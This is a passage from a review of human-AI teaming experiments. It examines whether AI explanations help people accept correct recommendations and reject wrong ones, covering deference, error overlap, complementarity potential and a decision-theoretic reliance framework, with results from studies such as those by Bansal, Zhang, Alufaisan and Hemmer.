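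Jakubik and colleagues expected real decision-makers to score near the middle of the range, but people who agree indiscriminately can score considerably lower. For the heatmap group, the middle of the range is 78.7%, while the formula for people who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones gives 71.2%. A team can therefore score below the middle of its range and still have shown some ability to tell them apart.

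Schoeffer and colleagues used this framework to reanalyse other experiments. In one that tested static and interactive explanations, the AI was right about 67% of the time. Participants followed 86% of its recommendations with static explanations and 88% with interactive ones, and their accuracy was about 61% in both groups. Schoeffer and colleagues judged that accuracy close to what participants would have achieved by accepting and rejecting recommendations at random.

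They also examined a study in which the AI was only 57.1% accurate. Explanations that highlighted task-relevant features raised agreement slightly, from 59.6% to 61.0%, but accuracy fell from 59.5% to 56.9%. Participants followed more of the wrong recommendations and slightly fewer of the right ones. Agreeing more often with an AI this close to chance barely improves accuracy, so the extra agreement did not make up for participants getting worse at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

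### Signs of discrimination

The arithmetic shows that deference alone could explain nearly all of the heatmap's benefit. Some participants may still have recognised some of the model's errors, and participants in the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues clearly did. The AI in that experiment was right 75% of the time. For deference alone to raise participants' accuracy from 46% to 74%, they would have had to switch to the AI's answer in 28 of every 29 disagreements, correcting almost none of its errors.

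They corrected roughly half of those errors, so they must often have told good advice from bad. It is unclear whether the explanations made this possible.

Green and Chen tested whether participants gave more weight to the model's estimates when those estimates were better. Across two tasks and five ways of presenting the advice, this happened in only one of the ten combinations, when people saw explanations in the loan task (p = 0.006). In the pretrial task, people who saw explanations gave less weight to the better estimates. Together, these results are weak evidence that explanations help people use advice selectively.

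### Explanations that do not raise agreement

Deference can account for a benefit from explanations only if the explanations make people follow the AI more. They often do, but participants in the house-price study who saw the two-feature model's weights followed it no more closely than those who saw an eight-feature model without weights. In a more recent example, a staged experiment by Cohen and colleagues from April 2026, accuracy was 49.8% after participants saw the AI's answer and 48.8% after they saw its explanation.

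The researchers had told participants that the AI was about 76% accurate. This was a rough average for the study's two models, one of which had solved 87.9% of a standard set of such puzzles and the other 10 of 16. It was not the AI's score on the trials, but the AI was still more accurate than the participants, so they could have become more accurate by deferring to it more. Their accuracy did not rise, which suggests that the explanations produced little additional deference.

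Cohen and colleagues examined 206 trials in which the participant's first answer differed from the AI's. When the AI was right, participants' accuracy was 64.8% after they saw its answer and 62.0% after they read or viewed the explanation. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 33.7% at both stages. The explanations did not lead people to accept more correct answers or reject more wrong ones.

Participants' confidence in their first answer better predicted whether they would switch to the AI's. They adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least confident and 35.9% of the time when they had been most confident.

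The experiment had only 27 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect of the explanations. Its design may also have weakened that effect, because participants saw the explanation only after deciding whether to accept the AI's answer. In the hotel-review experiment, participants saw the label and the heatmap together, so the heatmap could influence them before they decided.

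## Whether explanations help when people and AI are equally accurate

### A first test, with a ten-point gap

When people and an AI are equally accurate, people gain nothing by simply agreeing with the AI more often. In their income-prediction experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to bring people's accuracy close to the model's. Few crowd workers know how education or occupation related to income in 1994, so participants first practised on 20 cases with the correct answers. The researchers also printed, beside each fact about a person, how many people out of 10 with that characteristic earned more than $50,000. They drew equal numbers of cases from five bands of model confidence to compare how people treated more and less certain predictions. This also lowered the model's accuracy, because the sample contained far more doubtful cases than usual. People scored 65% alone and the model scored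 75%.

Half of the 72 participants saw the model's confidence score. When the score was above 80%, they relied on the model more often than participants who saw no scores, but at lower scores the two groups differed little. Participants who saw no scores relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. The scores therefore made people more selective about when to rely on the model, but their final decisions were no more accurate.

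Zhang and colleagues point out that the model was more accurate than people at every confidence level. When participants rejected a doubtful prediction, their own answer was no more likely to be right than the model's. They seldom disagreed with the model when it was confident, so their greater willingness to switch to its answer changed few decisions.

The researchers then recruited nine more people, who saw the model's prediction with a bar chart of SHAP values. They compared them with nine people from the first experiment who had seen only the prediction and nine who had also seen its confidence score. The explanations had no significant effect on how often people switched (p = .66). Accuracy did not differ significantly among the three groups either (p = .457), though people with explanations did slightly worse.

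With nine people per group, the experiment could detect only very large effects, and the people who saw explanations were recruited in a separate round. The researchers' account of why the charts may have failed is more useful than the results. When the model was unsure, the bars for and against a high income nearly cancelled out, but readers had to add them up to notice. Most people probably just checked whether the longest bar made sense. That bar often showed marital status, which is a sensible reason to predict a higher income whether or not the model is sure.

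The ten-point gap also left some reward for deference. A better test needed more participants and a model no more accurate than they were.

### Choosing cases to match the AI to its users

Bansal and colleagues tested this with 1,626 participants and three tasks. Participants judged whether beer reviews were mostly positive or negative, did the same for book reviews, and answered LSAT questions with four answer choices each. The researchers wanted tasks that crowd workers could do with little training, because an AI and a person can correct each other only if both have some skill.

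The researchers first measured the unaided accuracy of 50 crowd workers on each task. They then selected cases on which the AI would be about as accurate. The AI was RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further for each task.

| | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per participant | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| People's accuracy in the pilot | 87% | 85% | 67% |
| AI's accuracy on the chosen cases | 84% | 84% | 65% |
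| Bonus for total accuracy | Above 90% and above 95% | Above 90% and above 95% | 30%, 50% and 85% |

The researchers chose 50 reviews, of which the AI labeled 42 correctly, with the same error rate for positive and negative reviews. They used the AI's real answers, without weakening the model or inventing mistakes.

Participants earned a small sum for each correct answer as well as the bonuses in the table. For reviews, someone who copied the AI every time would score 84% and miss both bonuses. The first bonus required at least 46 correct answers out of 50, four more than the AI got. The incentive to outperform the AI was weaker on the LSAT, where copying it was enough for the first two bonuses but not the third.

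After each case, participants learned whether their answer was right, and the screen showed their accuracy so far. This gave them a chance to find out how reliable the AI was and how they compared with it. They also had to pass a short screening test, labelling four of six reviews correctly or answering two LSAT questions correctly. About 100 people completed each condition. (The paper gives 1,626 as the number recruited before screening, but its 17 groups of about 100 people would need roughly that many after screening.)

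### What participants saw

In each task, one group worked without the AI. A second group saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score, and served as the baseline for judging explanations. The remaining groups also saw some form of explanation along with the recommendation and score.

The simplest explanation supported only the AI's answer. For reviews, the program LIME picked out the words that had pushed the model towards its label, and the screen highlighted them. A second version explained the AI's top two answers. In reviews, it used one colour for words that suggested a positive opinion and another for words that suggested a negative one.

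The researchers had tried both versions in a pilot with beer reviews, a simpler model and 50 people per group. Neither improved overall accuracy. Explaining only the top answer did slightly better when the AI was right, and explaining two answers did better when it was wrong. Since a model's confidence tends to be lower when it is wrong, this suggested explaining one answer when confidence is high and two when it is low.

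An adaptive explanation supports one answer when the AI is confident and two competing answers when it is not. For reviews, Bansal and colleagues set the threshold at the model's median confidence, about 89%. Participants therefore saw one-sided explanations for 25 reviews and two-sided explanations for the other 25. The AI made eight errors, seven of them on reviews with two-sided explanations.

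Pilot participants had also complained that some highlights made little sense. To see whether better explanations would help, one of the researchers chose a short, convincing phrase for each side of every review. A further group saw these expert explanations in the adaptive format, while the other review groups saw machine-made ones.

Experts wrote all the LSAT explanations because the researchers found no program that could produce reasonable ones. The arguments for correct answers came from a test-preparation book. The book had no arguments for wrong answers, so one researcher wrote those in the same style. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants therefore read a plausible human-written argument for it.

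### Teams beat the AI, with or without explanations

On beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate and the AI was 84% accurate. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89%, which is called complementary performance because it is higher than either alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's top answer reached 88%.

Every group with AI assistance achieved complementary performance on all three tasks, unlike the teams in the eight earlier results that Bansal and colleagues collected. People given confidence scores were 2.2% more accurate than unaided people on book reviews and 20.1% more accurate on the LSAT.

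No form of explanation was significantly more effective than the confidence score. The table gives each comparison's p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the two displays were equally effective.

| Comparison | Beer reviews | Book reviews | LSAT questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top answer explained, against confidence only | .24 | .22 | .64 |
| Adaptive explanation, against confidence only | .31 | .28 | .87 |
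| Top answer explained, against top two explained | .40 | .42 | .68 |
| Adaptive: expert against machine-made | .19 | .43 | No machine-made version |

In the beer-review experiment, explaining the top answer had no significant effect, but the estimate was fairly precise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated here from the published standard deviations and group sizes of 100, runs from a loss of about 2.5 points to a gain of about half a point. The gains of 10.6 points in the hotel-review experiment and six points in the nutrition experiment are far outside that range. The interval accounts for differences between participants but not between reviews. Everyone judged the same 50 reviews, and another set might have given a somewhat different result.

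Participants viewed the explanations more favorably. On beer reviews, 70% of those with expert adaptive explanations rated the AI's assistance as useful, compared with 57% of those with confidence scores alone. The figures were 65% and 49% for books, and 63% and 45% for the LSAT.

### Right and wrong recommendations

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's top answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The overall scores don't show these opposite effects because they combine both cases. Bansal and colleagues concluded that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation "regardless of its correctness".

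The AI was right about beer reviews more than five times as often as it was wrong, so a gain of one percentage point in people's accuracy when it was right would cancel a loss of about five points when it was wrong. People can become much worse at catching the AI's errors even when their overall accuracy changes little, which matters wherever those errors have serious consequences.

Book reviews did not fit the pattern. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its top answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. The researchers suspected that the AI's mistakes on books were easy for people to spot. They reported no significance tests for these splits, and with only seven or eight wrong recommendations per task, one or two unusual cases could strongly affect the results. The conclusion that explanations increase acceptance whether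 or not the AI is right is too general, since it holds for two of the three tasks.

Adaptive explanations had some of the intended effect but did not improve people's overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw them did better than those with one-sided explanations when the AI was wrong, and better than those with two-sided explanations when it was right. On all three tasks, people agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low.

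Bansal and colleagues suggest two possible explanations, but neither explains much about the reviews. The first is that people may have missed errors the AI made with high confidence. Only one of the AI's eight errors was in the high-confidence half, so missing it would account for at most one wrong label in 50 reviews. The second is that people may have rejected a wrong answer without finding the right one. A review has only two possible labels, so anyone who rejects the wrong one has chosen the right one.

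A likelier reason is that the AI was usually right even when it was unsure. It labeled 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews correctly. If a two-sided explanation makes people equally more sceptical of all 25 labels, they lose more correct answers than they gain. To improve accuracy, the explanation has to make people doubt the seven wrong labels without making them doubt the 18 correct ones, and arguments for both sides may not help them identify the wrong ones.

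### What deference could have contributed

The switching formula gives a very different result for this experiment than for the earlier ones. On beer reviews the AI was two points more accurate than unaided people, so a group that deferred to it completely would gain two points. People with confidence scores gained seven, so at least five of those points must have come from discrimination. By the same reasoning, people with explanations gained at least four points from discrimination.

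That calculation treats the participants as equally skilled, but they were not. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, a 2024 study of three kinds of explanation, warns that group averages hide the difference between people who start out better than the AI and those who start out worse. Weak participants can gain a lot by copying the AI, while strong ones lose nothing if they ignore it.

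If everyone less accurate than the AI had copied it on every beer review and everyone else had ignored it, the average would have risen from 82% to about 87%, assuming unaided scores followed a bell curve with the published standard deviation of nine points. People with confidence scores reached 89%, so some of them must have judged individual recommendations well. But that judgement could have added closer to two points than five.

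Confidence scores gave people an easy way to do this. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where its confidence was high and on 18 of the 25 where it was low. Someone who copied the AI on the high-confidence reviews and ignored it on the rest would score 89% overall if they were as accurate on the rest as unaided people were on all the reviews. Participants may have found the low-confidence reviews harder, so this is only an illustration, but it shows that a simple rule could produce most of the benefit.

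Bansal and colleagues analysed 409 written answers about how people had used the AI. Ninety people mentioned its confidence, and about a quarter of these gave a cut-off below which they trusted it less. The average cut-off for beer reviews was 83%. People were about equally likely to mention confidence whether or not they had also seen explanations.

Only 17 people said they had used an explanation to check the AI's reasoning. One wrote that the AI "focuses on the wrong points at times", which made them more cautious. Supporters of explanations had hoped people would use them this way, but few seem to have done so.

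*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* independently reanalyzes the LSAT data. It compares participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees both the person's own answer and the AI's, and always chooses the one more likely to be right. It then considers a second ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI as often as the participants did, but can choose the best cases for doing so.

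The second decision-maker scored almost as well as the first. Participants did follow the AI too often, but this alone lowered their scores only slightly, so persuading them to trust it less overall would have helped very little. Following it on the wrong questions lowered their scores much more. Explanations did not significantly reduce either loss. These results shift the emphasis of the original paper, which attributed the lack of improvement mainly to overreliance.

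### Objections to the experiment

The choice of cases can influence the result. Bansal and colleagues selected reviews so that the AI would get a particular score, and they kept only unambiguous ones because a decision's accuracy can't be judged when the correct label is unclear. That is a fair reason, but excluding ambiguous reviews may have made explanations less useful. A reader who can plainly see that a review is negative doesn't need highlighted words to tell that the label "positive" is wrong.

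The researchers also defend matching the accuracy of people and AI. An organisation has most reason to pair a person with an AI when each can correct the other. If explanations do not help there, they argue, complementary performance will be even harder to achieve when one partner is much better. This answers critics who also want complementary performance, but it leaves open whether explanations could raise people above their unaided accuracy by encouraging them to defer to a better AI.

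The experiment also cannot show whether explanations improve on a bare recommendation, because participants in every assisted group saw confidence scores. The hotel-review and nutrition experiments had made that comparison and found a benefit. Bansal and colleagues changed the task, the accuracy gap and the baseline together, rather than repeating those experiments with a less accurate AI. They used confidence scores because they considered these the stronger baseline.

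Participants also saw the AI's advice from the start, which may have discouraged independent reasoning, particularly on reviews, where the highlights lay on top of the text. Explanations might help more when someone has already thought about the case. On the LSAT, the advice appeared in a separate panel, and participants more often reported answering first and checking the AI afterwards, but explanations did not help there either. This is some evidence that seeing the advice early was not why explanations failed to help, although participants could still look at the panel at any time.

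Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the AI's advice only after the person has answered, or explaining it only when the person and the AI disagree. Either might encourage independent thought, but people would have to work through every case themselves, so the AI would no longer save them time.

They also concede that they studied only crowd workers doing everyday tasks and tested only accuracy. The result may not hold for doctors or other specialists, who might notice flaws in an explanation that a layperson would miss. Of the participants who said they had used the highlights in reviews, about three in ten said the highlights helped them read faster. An explanation that saves time without reducing accuracy would be worth having, but the researchers did not measure whether these participants were faster.

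### A test with randomly drawn cases

In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) reported an independent experiment that avoids two of these objections. They drew cases at random for each participant and compared AI recommendations with and without explanations.

The researchers recruited 300 crowd workers and divided them equally among six groups. Half predicted incomes from census records. The other half predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, using the data behind a well-known investigation of the COMPAS program. For each task, one group had no AI, one saw the AI's prediction, and one saw the prediction with an explanation. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned the correct answer after each.

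The explanations were short rules called anchors. An anchor lists a few facts about the case that are enough to determine the model's prediction, whatever the other facts are. The researchers chose this format because earlier work had found that people predicted a model's behaviour more accurately with anchors than with lists of weighted features.

For reoffending, people alone scored 63.7% and the AI 69.2%. This gap of 5.5 points is wider than the one on the beer reviews but narrower than the one in the income experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where the AI scored 83.9%. They show the score of unaided people only in a chart, but participants were clearly much less accurate than the AI, because only one person in 100 outperformed it even with its help.

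People judged incomes more accurately with the AI's predictions than without them, whether they saw the predictions alone (p < .01) or with explanations (p < .001). The difference between the two assisted groups was not significant (p = .28). For reoffending, neither the predictions nor the explanations had a significant effect (all p-values were above .75).

We would expect this contrast between the tasks if most of the benefit came from deference, because people had much more to gain from following the AI on incomes than on reoffending. On reoffending, someone who switched to the AI's answer in 30% of disagreements, whether it was right or wrong, would gain only 1.6 points, too little to detect with 50 people per group.

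Participants followed the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong, so they had some ability to judge its predictions or the cases themselves. Explanations did not significantly change this, nor did they make people follow the AI more often overall. Unlike in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the explanations do not seem to have persuaded people. Many participants may have paid little attention to the AI. Of the 200 who saw its predictions, 80 described a strategy based on the data and did not mention the AI.

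Few people outperformed the AI. When predicting reoffending, 10 of the 50 people who saw only the AI's predictions outperformed it, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw explanations. These numbers are too small to show that explanations did harm, but they are no evidence that explanations helped people correct the AI.

Alufaisan and colleagues planned their experiment to detect medium-sized effects, so they could have missed a gain of two or three points. They add that without the group that saw only predictions, it would have been "reasonable but flawed" to conclude that explainable AI had improved decisions about incomes.

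### Later experiments

More recent studies have repeated parts of these tests, but few included an unaided group to confirm that people and the AI were equally accurate. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* recorded people's initial accuracy by having them answer before they saw the AI's advice. Participants achieved complementary performance with each of the three kinds of explanation and with no explanation, which agrees with the result for beer reviews, book reviews and the LSAT.

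Language models can now write explanations in fluent prose, which one might expect to work better than coloured words or rules. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), some of whom worked on the reoffending experiment, tested such explanations with 320 people in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. The predictions and explanations came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Participants predicted incomes or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

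Accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (p = .44). People who read neutral explanations followed the AI significantly more often than people who saw only its prediction (p = .03). An exploratory analysis suggested that much of the increase came from cases where the AI was wrong. GPT-4o was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases, depending on the task and the style of explanation, so people who followed it more often should have become slightly more accurate even if they had chosen the extra cases at random. They apparently lost that advantage because they became worse at telling its right predictions from its wrong ones.

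Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance as much as neutral ones, perhaps because participants found them suspicious. About 30% of people outperformed the AI when they saw only its prediction, compared with 31% with neutral explanations and 22.5% and 23.8% with the two persuasive styles. These differences were not statistically significant. Marusich and colleagues tested what explanations add to a recommendation, but they had no unaided group, so they could not measure the accuracy gap between unaided people and the AI.

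One recent experiment suggests the opposite. Cohen and colleagues again used the LSAT, asking 80 university students to answer ten questions each. They chose questions so that ChatGPT-5 got six right and four wrong. One group read explanations written by ChatGPT-5, and another read the expert explanations that Bansal and colleagues had used.

| What participants saw | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's answer when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
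|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students who read ChatGPT-5's explanations did significantly better than every other group, and were the only ones to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Compared with students who saw only the AI's answer, they gained about 16 points by accepting more of its correct answers and 8 by correcting more of its mistakes. Deference cannot account for the whole improvement, because students who were merely more inclined to agree with the AI would have corrected fewer of its mistakes.

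The experiment was small, with 20 students per group, all answering the same ten questions. The paper also prints the same test statistic for accuracy and for error correction, so one is probably a misprint. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when people and AI are equally accurate. No group worked without the AI, and students who saw only its answer scored well below it, which suggests that they were less accurate than the AI on their own. Even so, this is the clearest case among these experiments of explanations helping people both to accept good advice and to reject bad advice.

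## Whether equal accuracy leaves people room to correct the AI

When an AI is as accurate on average as its users, they gain nothing by simply agreeing with it, but they and the AI may still be unable to correct each other's mistakes. Suppose a person and an AI each get 84 of 100 cases right and fail on the same 16. Anyone who chooses between their answers will score 84%, whatever explanation the AI gives, if any, so an experiment on those cases would show no benefit from explanations.

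### How error overlap limits the gain

Error overlap is the extent to which people and an AI fail on the same cases. In the switching formula, *d₂* is the share of cases in which only the person is right. When the AI is more accurate than the person, *d₂* is also the most accuracy a team can gain over the AI by choosing between the person's answer and the AI's.

The two accuracies do not determine *d₂*. If errors are independent, people do as well on the cases the AI gets wrong as on any others, and *d₂* = *h*(1 − *a*). For the hotel reviews, where people scored 51% and the AI 87%, that is 0.51 × 0.13, or 6.6% of cases. For the beer reviews, at 82% and 84%, it is 0.82 × 0.16, or 13.1%. Matching accuracy seems to double the room, but the amount of overlap can matter more:

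| Share of cases in which only the person is right | 51% against 87% | 82% against 84% |
|---|---|---|
| Person fails wherever the AI fails | 0% | 0% |
| Errors are independent | 6.6% | 13.1% |
| Person succeeds wherever the AI fails | 13% | 16% |

When a person and an AI are equally accurate, the person can have less room to correct the AI than when their accuracy differs. Bansal and colleagues accept this, noting that a weak partner can be valuable if its errors are independent, and that comparable accuracy "does not guarantee complementary partners".

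For example, the AI's advice helped people much less with the book reviews than with the LSAT questions, raising their accuracy by only 2.2% in relative terms. The researchers attribute the small gain to greater overlap between the AI's errors and people's. Elsewhere, however, they report that most people working alone correctly judged most of the book reviews that the AI got wrong, which would have left plenty of room to correct it. They also say that few reviews were hard for people and easy for the AI, so the AI had little to add.

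These statements are hard to reconcile. Since *a* − *h* = *d₁* − *d₂*, partners with equal accuracy have equal room to correct each other. On book reviews, the pilot participants and the AI differed in accuracy by about a percentage point, so the two shares should have been almost equal. Perhaps people's mistakes were scattered over many reviews instead of falling on a few hard ones. Participants may also have left some of the room unused, since 30% of those judging book reviews reported mostly ignoring the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT. We cannot tell from the 2.2% gain alone whether there was little room for correction or participants didn't use the room they had.

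### Complementarity potential and its sources

In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) offer a way to measure how much room people have to correct the AI. They call the more accurate partner's errors the complementarity potential, because a perfect team would eliminate them all. The inherent part of this potential consists of errors that the other partner could correct. It equals *d₂* for right-or-wrong decisions when the AI is more accurate. The collaborative part consists of cases that neither partner gets right alone.

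In their illustration, the AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong and the person gets 15 wrong, including 5 that both get wrong. The potential is 13 cases, of which 8 are inherent and 5 collaborative. To get any of those 5 right, the team has to work out an answer that neither partner started with. On a yes-or-no question, that means rejecting an answer they both gave.

Hemmer and colleagues argue that a person and an AI could do better together than either would alone because they may differ in information or in capability. A radiologist may know a patient's history when the AI has only the scan. Even with the same information, people and AI may process it differently and so make different mistakes.

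Their first experiment gave some participants information the AI lacked. The AI estimated house prices from the address, size and number of rooms, while these participants could also see a photograph of the house. The photograph raised the inherent potential, measured in average error, from about $43,000 to $62,000. Teams with the photograph beat the AI by about $15,000, while teams without it did not significantly beat the AI. But the photograph also made people more accurate on their own, so the experiment changed both overlap and the accuracy gap.

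The second experiment changed overlap while holding accuracy constant. Participants sorted distorted pictures of everyday things, such as dogs and cars, into 16 categories, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer. One group worked with an ordinary image classifier. The other worked with a classifier that the researchers had also trained on people's answers, to encourage it to do well on pictures that people find hard. The researchers then chose 15 pictures on which each AI made four errors.

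| | Ordinary AI | Complementary AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 68 |
| People's error rate alone | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| AI's error rate alone | 26.7% | 26.7% |
| Cases in which only the person was right | 6.4% | 24.8% |
| Team's error rate | 24.7% | 14.6% |

Reducing overlap improved the team's accuracy by ten percentage points, about as much as the heatmap had added in the hotel-review experiment. The two AIs were equally accurate, and neither gave explanations. A researcher who knew only the average accuracies would have expected the two groups to perform alike.

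People also used a larger share of the room to correct the AI when there was more of it. By Hemmer and colleagues' measure, they realised 58% of the inherent potential with the ordinary AI and 89% with the complementary one. The complementary AI tended to fail on pictures that people found easy, so its mistakes were probably easy to notice. The human-AI team still lost a net 9.9 points elsewhere, mainly by giving wrong answers when the AI had been right.

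If people and the ordinary AI had made errors independently, only the people would have been right in about 18.7% of cases. The actual share was about a third of that. The researchers hand-picked a small set of pictures, so this fraction may not hold elsewhere, but it is a reason not to assume that errors are independent.

### Testing the AI on unfamiliar cases

Another way to give people room to correct the AI is to test it on cases unlike those it learned from. Researchers usually split one dataset at random into training and test cases, which lets the AI rely on patterns that hold equally well in both. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, argued that this makes the AI look better than it is. They expected people to cope better when the test cases differ from the training data ("out-of-distribution" cases),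 and to notice when the AI applies a pattern that no longer fits.

The researchers used three tasks. In the first, participants predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in the second, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. For both, the researchers trained the AI only on defendants older than about 25, then tested it on both older and younger ones. In the third task, participants read a short biography and guessed which of five professions the person had. The researchers trained the AI on longer biographies and included some shorter ones in the test.

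Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and each participant judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no AI help. The other five saw explanations during training, and three of them also saw explanations during the test. Some of the explanations were interactive, so participants could, for example, change a defendant's age and see the effect on the prediction.

| Accuracy alone | People, familiar | AI, familiar | People, unfamiliar | AI, unfamiliar |
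|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violations | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Professions | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On familiar cases, the AI was more accurate than every group in all three tasks. On unfamiliar cases, the accuracy gap narrowed significantly for every group but one, though no group significantly outperformed the AI. All groups were still significantly less accurate than the AI in the task about professions, but people and the AI were about equally accurate in the two tasks about defendants.

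Much of this narrowing came from the AI getting worse. In the tasks about defendants, people working alone also did about five points worse when the defendants were younger. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap could shrink even if people behaved as before. But they also found that people followed fewer of the AI's wrong predictions about younger defendants, which is some sign of useful scepticism. The researchers had picked the age and length cut-offs to produce a large drop in the AI's accuracy, so a natural change in the cases might produce a smaller one.

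The pretrial task came closer to equal accuracy than the beer reviews, with a gap of 0.9 points, but still produced no complementary performance. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparable accuracy is not enough to produce it. Participants found interactive explanations more useful than static ones, but the interactive explanations did not improve accuracy over the static ones. The experiment cannot show whether explanations helped on unfamiliar cases, because no group saw the AI's predictions without explanations.

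### Room that a decision-maker could actually use

The pretrial result also shows a weakness in *d₂* as a measure, which is that it can be high even when people have no way to tell when to correct the AI. The researchers had balanced the outcomes, so guessing would score 50%, and both the people and the AI did little better than that. If their errors on the younger defendants were independent, only the person would be right in about 25% of cases. Two people who answer yes-or-no questions by tossing coins will also each be right when the other is wrong in 25% of cases, but nobody can use this to improve accuracy, because nothing about a case shows which of them is right.

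Zhang and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in income prediction. People were 65% accurate and the model 75%, so if their errors had been independent, only the person would have been right in 16% of cases, more than for the beer reviews. But people tended to struggle with the same cases as the model, so relying on themselves when it was unsure did not help.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* replaces hindsight with a benchmark that a decision-maker could in principle reach. That benchmark is the ideal decision-maker of its LSAT reanalysis, who knows how often the person and the AI are right in cases like the one at hand, but not who is right this time. The framework uses four scores:

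- *R₀*, the baseline, is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is better.
- *R* is the ideal decision-maker's score.
- *Rₘ* is the ideal decision-maker's score if they must follow the AI as often as real participants did when the two answers differed.
- *B* is the score of the real participants.

The usable room is *R* − *R₀*. Dividing by it puts different experiments on the same scale:

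reliance loss = (*R* − *Rₘ*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

discrimination loss = (*Rₘ* − *B*) / (*R* − *R₀*)

Reliance loss comes from following the AI too much or too little, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. In an invented example, the AI scores 84%, participants score 87%, and the ideal decision-maker scores 92%, or 90% when held to the participants' overall level of reliance. The usable room is the gap between the AI and the ideal decision-maker, which is 8 points here and zero for the coin-tossers. Participants captured 3 of the 8 points, losing 2 to reliance loss and 3 to discrimination loss.

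In the framework's reanalysis of Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, the ideal decision-maker scored only marginally above the AI. The main method of estimating the ideal score tends to set it too high when every case is different, as reviews are, so the true room for improvement may have been even smaller. Unaided participants were close to guessing, and even perfect use of their guesses could add little to a model that was 87% accurate. The reanalysis concludes that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance. By the same reasoning, the participants' failure to beat the AI is not evidence against heatmaps.

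The reanalysis also attributes the accuracy statement's advantage over the heatmap to smaller discrimination loss, which is puzzling because participants saw the same statement with every review. Lai and Tan's one-step trials also make the two losses hard to separate.

### Choosing what to explain

The four researchers behind that framework have since used it to design explanations. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025), retitled *The Value of Information in Human-AI Decision-making* for a 2026 conference, Guo, Wu and colleagues measure how much an ideal decision-maker who already knows the person's decision would gain from also seeing the AI's prediction. A high value means that the prediction contains useful information that people have not already taken into account.

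They tested this with 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised their estimates with an AI's help. Participants saw six features of each house, but the researchers relabelled two of them "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values so that people could make little sense of them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. The two AIs' average errors were almost identical, at 14.3% and 14.5% of the price, but the first AI could add more than twice as much to people's judgements.

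Some participants saw no explanation, some saw ordinary SHAP values, and some saw the same values with highlights on the features that gave the AI information people lacked. With the first AI, people's errors fell by 5.96 percentage points with no explanation, 5.88 with SHAP values and 6.94 with the highlights. Only the highlighted version improved on giving no explanation, by about one point.

This is encouraging, but the gain is small, and Guo and colleagues built the difference in information into the task. They call the experiment a proof of concept. They also measured improvement against people working alone, so the result does not show that the teams beat the AI. The highlights could have reduced errors by leading people to defer to a more accurate model. But errors fell by only 5.31 points when the highlights accompanied the second AI, which was just as accurate, so a general willingness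 to follow highlighted advice probably does not explain the whole gain.

The experiment also concerns what the AI can add to the person, while the room to correct an AI depends on what the person can add to it. The same calculation can be used for both. When Guo and colleagues applied it to chest X-rays, they found that radiologists' reports contained useful information missing from the AI models' predictions, and vice versa.

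### Formal conditions for beating both partners

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the conditions for synergy, where a team of a person and an AI beats both the person and the AI working alone. If people change their answer only when the AI disagrees with them, synergy depends on two conditions. The team beats the AI if people are right more often than wrong in the disagreements where they keep their own answer. It beats the unaided person if the AI is right more often than wrong in the disagreements where people switch.

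These conditions follow almost directly from counting cases. Compared with the AI alone, the team gets one more case right each time a person keeps a right answer when the AI is wrong, and one fewer each time a person keeps a wrong answer when the AI is right. The conditions show where a team succeeded or failed, but not why people made the choices they did.

They are useful in practice because of the counts they require. Campagner and colleagues applied them to seven sets of clinical decisions, in which doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, and found synergy in three of them. The comparison below covers two of the seven sets, using percentages calculated from the published counts.

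| | Knee MRI scans | Spinal X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 76.3% | 78.8% |
| AI alone | 80.2% | 77.8% |
| Only the doctor was right | 14.4% | 17.4% |
| Only the AI was right | 18.3% | 16.3% |
| Kept their answer when only they were right | 202 of 223 | 45 of 50 |
| Switched when only the AI was right | 46 of 284 | 38 of 47 |
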